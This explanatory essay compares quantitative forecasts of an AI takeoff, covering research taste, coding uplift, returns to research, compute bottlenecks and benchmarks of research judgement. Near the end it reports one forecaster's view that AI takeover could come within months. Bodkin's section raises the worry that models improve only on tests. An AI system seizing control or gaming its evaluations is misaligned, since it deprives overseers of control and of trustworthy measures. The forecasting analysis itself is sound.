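Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, but the company soon runs short of compute for them. After that, most of the gains come from better research taste, because a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. The fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which improving taste alone is enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last.

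In the notation used for other models, this requires r·t > 1, where t is the percentage rise in research effort that comes from taste when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. The forecasters' settings from August 2026, reported by the AI Futures Project, allow a rough calculation of t:

| | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste AI gains per year of progress at the 2025 pace, in standard deviations | 3 | 2.3 | 2.69 |
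| Advantage of the best researcher's taste over the median researcher's | 4 times | 4 times | 4.35 times |
| Median date for the Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| 90th percentile | April 2030 | October 2070 | January 2050 |

Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, and a year of progress at the 2025 pace multiplies effective compute by 12. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI would get four times as much from each experiment after such a year. That makes t about 0.56, so a taste-only singularity needs an r above 1.8. With Lifland's settings, it needs an r above 2.3. The highest central estimate of r, 1.89, is above the first threshold but below the second. Improvements in coding and a growing supply of chips would also help, so progress could keep accelerating even if better taste alone were not enough.

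The dates in the table depend mainly on coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple model based on coding uplift, which is how many times as productive AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median settings were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling of (uplift − 1) every five months. Growing (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, the date moves to November 2027. If the doubling time stays at five months but the August 2026 uplift is only 1.5, the date moves to October 2028.

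Their overall forecast also used METR's time horizons and AI company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the settings for all three methods.

The group's forecast dates have moved a long way in both directions. Its April 2025 model predicted a similar coding milestone in 2027 or 2028. Its December 2025 model predicted 2032, mostly because it assumed a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's time horizons had grown faster than he expected, and he had also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

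In the model, the supply of chips grows along a fixed path that AI cannot speed up. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a 43 per cent chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years. He raised his own estimate to 60 per cent, largely because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, chip production and the economy. But in August the group updated the model to include the training run needed to turn better software into a better AI, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

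### Filtering the model through METR's estimate

Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. This fits METR's figures if 80 per cent of a doubling is measured on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

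They then used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
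| Davidson's toy model, assuming a software explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume no further acceleration from automation, yet two of them still give dates in 2027. An early date therefore requires mainly that progress is already fast and that little further progress is needed. It doesn't require r to be above one or σ to have any particular value.

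The February date deserves less weight than the others. Filtering keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate, which were rare and so probably combine unusual settings. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predictions became slower. They have several hypotheses about why the original model was wrong, but no strong conclusion.

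The filter also depends on how much of the doubling is due to AI. If AI labour accounts for only 44 per cent of it, as Tadepalli's argument about research compute implies, the speed-up from AI labour is a factor of about 1.4.

All things considered, everyone in the group expects the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

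### The same parameters side by side

The table compares these models with Tadepalli's in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Parameter | Davidson (2023) | Davidson and Houlden | AI Futures Model | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | Includes | Includes: 1.2 at first, then falling | Includes, as ideas getting harder to find | Includes: 1.07 |
| σ between compute for experiments and labour | Includes experiments; σ between tasks is 0.67 | Fixes, in effect at 1 | Includes, as a limit on what faster coding can achieve | Omits; σ between tasks is 0.61 |
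| Speed of task automation | Includes, through the 10,000-fold gap | Omits: starts after full automation | Includes, for coding and then taste | Includes, from time horizons |
| Growth of chips | Includes, with help from AI | Fixes the stock | Fixes the growth path | Fixes the stock |
| Parallelisation and waiting | Includes a constant penalty for parallel work | Includes diminishing returns to parallel labour | Includes the wait for training runs | Includes a constant λ, as part of r |
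| Research judgement | Omits as a separate skill | Omits as a separate skill | Includes | Omits: better judgement counts as efficiency |

No model in the table includes every parameter in a form that can change with AI progress. Only Davidson's 2023 model lets AI speed up the growth of chips, and only the AI Futures Model treats judgement as a separate skill. None includes Trammell's idea that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once might grow too slowly.

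### Whether it accelerates, and how soon

Whether progress accelerates after full automation depends on whether r is above one. The starting pace doesn't affect this condition, but it greatly affects how soon anyone would notice an acceleration.

Each 1 per cent improvement in technology raises its growth rate, g, by m per cent, where m is λ − β. When m is constant, 1/g falls by m every year. For the pace to rise tenfold, 1/g has to fall by 90 per cent, which takes 0.9/(m·g) years at the starting value of g. With the parallelisation exponent λ at 0.6, the formula gives these times:

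| r | Starting from a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year | Starting eight times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never | Never |
| 1.2 | 9 years | 14 months |
| 1.9 | 3.2 years | 5 months |

An initial eightfold speed-up doesn't produce sustained acceleration if r is 0.8, but if r is 1.2, it makes a slow acceleration very fast. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, research would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

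The speed at which AI takes over tasks determines when full automation begins. While people still do some of the work, that speed also has to keep up with the growth of AI labour, or the feedback loop weakens.

Other parameters affect only the timing or size of the takeoff. A smaller gap between today's AI and a Superhuman AI Researcher makes it start sooner, and long training runs delay each new generation of AI. The physical limits of software determine where it ends. A growing supply of chips can keep progress fast even when software alone couldn't, so a forecast of fast progress doesn't necessarily predict a software intelligence explosion.

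### Why σ explains only 2 per cent

Tadepalli ran his simulation 200,000 times with random values for six inputs, and 49 per cent of the runs led to a software explosion. In another 37 per cent, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly. He doesn't treat the 49 per cent as a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

He then calculated how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear if researchers learned the exact value of each input:

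| Input | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| How common long tasks are | 2% |
| σ between research tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of the growth in time horizons | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | 0% |

Learning all the inputs except efficiency progress would remove 24 per cent of the uncertainty. The remaining 31 per cent comes from how the inputs combine. For example, slow efficiency progress matters less when research staff has also grown slowly. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

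σ counts for so little because it affects only the requirement that AI take over tasks fast enough. That requirement is easy to meet with his central settings, even with σ at zero. In 80 per cent of the draws, efficiency was the tighter constraint, and σ has no effect on efficiency.

This σ, between research tasks, also isn't the one in the dispute over scarce compute, which is between labour and compute for experiments. Applying Whitfill and Wu's conditions to Tadepalli's ranges for efficiency progress and staff growth shows how much the second σ could matter:

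| σ between labour and compute for experiments | r needed for an explosion | Share of draws with a high enough r |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Above 1 | 56% |
| 1, with compute at half of research costs | Above 2 | 7–8% |
| 1, with compute at two-thirds of costs | Above 3 | About 1% |
| Below 1 | No value is high enough while ideas get harder to find | 0% |

Moving this second σ from just above one to just below it therefore changes the answer completely, unless better algorithms also increase the supply of experiments, as Davidson argues they do. In practice the change would be less abrupt, because the ceiling on research effort is high when σ is just below one.

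A sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs in the model, over the ranges its author chose, so the 2 per cent figure doesn't show that bottlenecks are unimportant.

### Two kinds of research judgement

Research judgement, or "taste", has recently become easier to measure. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code for all of them, so that the test measured taste rather than programming ability. A researcher who reached an expert's score with half the computing time counted as having twice the taste.

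The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 on this scale (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), which compares models with the best human attempt at each problem. The leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Sherburn looked at the quality of the final results instead of the compute used, the trend hadn't sped up. The evidence for a sudden rise in taste therefore depends partly on how one measures it.

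Sherburn's test also gave the models their problems, so it didn't measure how well they choose them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Human researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and the model Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Because the test uses human opinion as the standard, it could underrate a model whose judgement was better than people's. Still, it suggests that models' ability to choose what to work on may lag behind their ability to design experiments.

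Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built this difference into a variant of the AI Futures Model. Research in his version has three steps:

1. Researchers use their judgement to find a good result in small experiments.
2. They apply the best result at full scale. "Transfer" is the share of the gain that survives on the company's tests.
3. The company uses the improved model for real work. "Validity" is how well a gain on tests carries over to what the company actually wanted.

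AI can practise predicting transfer, because a larger experiment soon shows whether the prediction was right. Judging validity is harder to learn, because someone has to notice when a model has only become better at the test, and this may take a long time to show up in real-world use. Bodkin therefore sets AI's judgement about transfer to improve by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures Model, but its judgement about validity by only 0.5.

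With both parameters at 3, his model gives June 2027 as the date for AI that dominates top experts. Lowering only validity to 0.5 moves the date to February 2029, 20 months later.

When judgement about validity improves only a sixth as fast per unit of progress, the wait from November 2026 becomes about four times as long, from 7 months to 27. It grows less than sixfold because the rest of the research keeps speeding up, so a year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace takes less and less time. Slow growth in this kind of judgement therefore delays the takeoff in Bodkin's model but doesn't prevent it.

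The value of 0.5 is an assumption that the two benchmarks don't establish. But it is a reasonable test of the November forecasts, because most measures of AI progress favour gains that are easy to check. Bodkin's model keeps the stock of chips growing by about 180 per cent a year in both cases, so the test doesn't cover a takeoff with a fixed stock.

### What the November forecasts rest on

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast rests mostly on research judgement. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

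He draws on the example of mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without first showing that it could ask profound questions. He says mathematicians value new concepts for their own sake, but AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter. A persistent search through ideas from neighbouring fields could therefore be enough to find them. He adds that researchers might have found the transformer two years earlier, since they already knew several of its ingredients.

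This is a good argument that AI will make many useful discoveries, but a weaker one that AI will know which discoveries matter outside the tests. In Bodkin's terms, mathematics is much more like transfer than validity, because a proof is either correct or not. If validity improves slowly, Patel's 2030 date could still be right, but his suggestion of 2027 would be too early.

Paul Christiano's forecast puts more weight on the present pace. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents it as one of two prominent reactions to METR's report. Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and he calls for a pause. He is forecasting a loss of human control, so his date isn't directly comparable with a date for an automated AI researcher. It also depends on whether AI systems would try to take control and could succeed,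 which none of the models in the table predicts.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He is cautious mainly because small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to large differences in dates. The formula for the time to a tenfold pace is also sensitive to small differences. Lowering r from 1.2 to 1.1 nearly doubles the wait, and no existing estimate of r is anywhere near that precise.

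The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagrees mainly about which tasks people will keep. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. So even if AI did every task on Anthropic's list, he would expect no sudden jump. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code, which ship somewhat faster, but he finds it unclear whether their users are better off.

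His argument holds only if this leftover work remains a substantial part of research. Even if nothing could replace that work, research effort could rise 20-fold if the work made up 5 per cent of the tasks, but only fourfold if it made up 25 per cent. Nobody has measured how much work lies between the tasks on a company's list, so the software precedent is suggestive but not conclusive.

Narayanan also worries that researchers who rely on the same few models will pursue similar ideas. That would lower the benefit of adding more AI researchers, so this part of his case depends on parallelisation. This argument could be right even if AI eventually took over every task.
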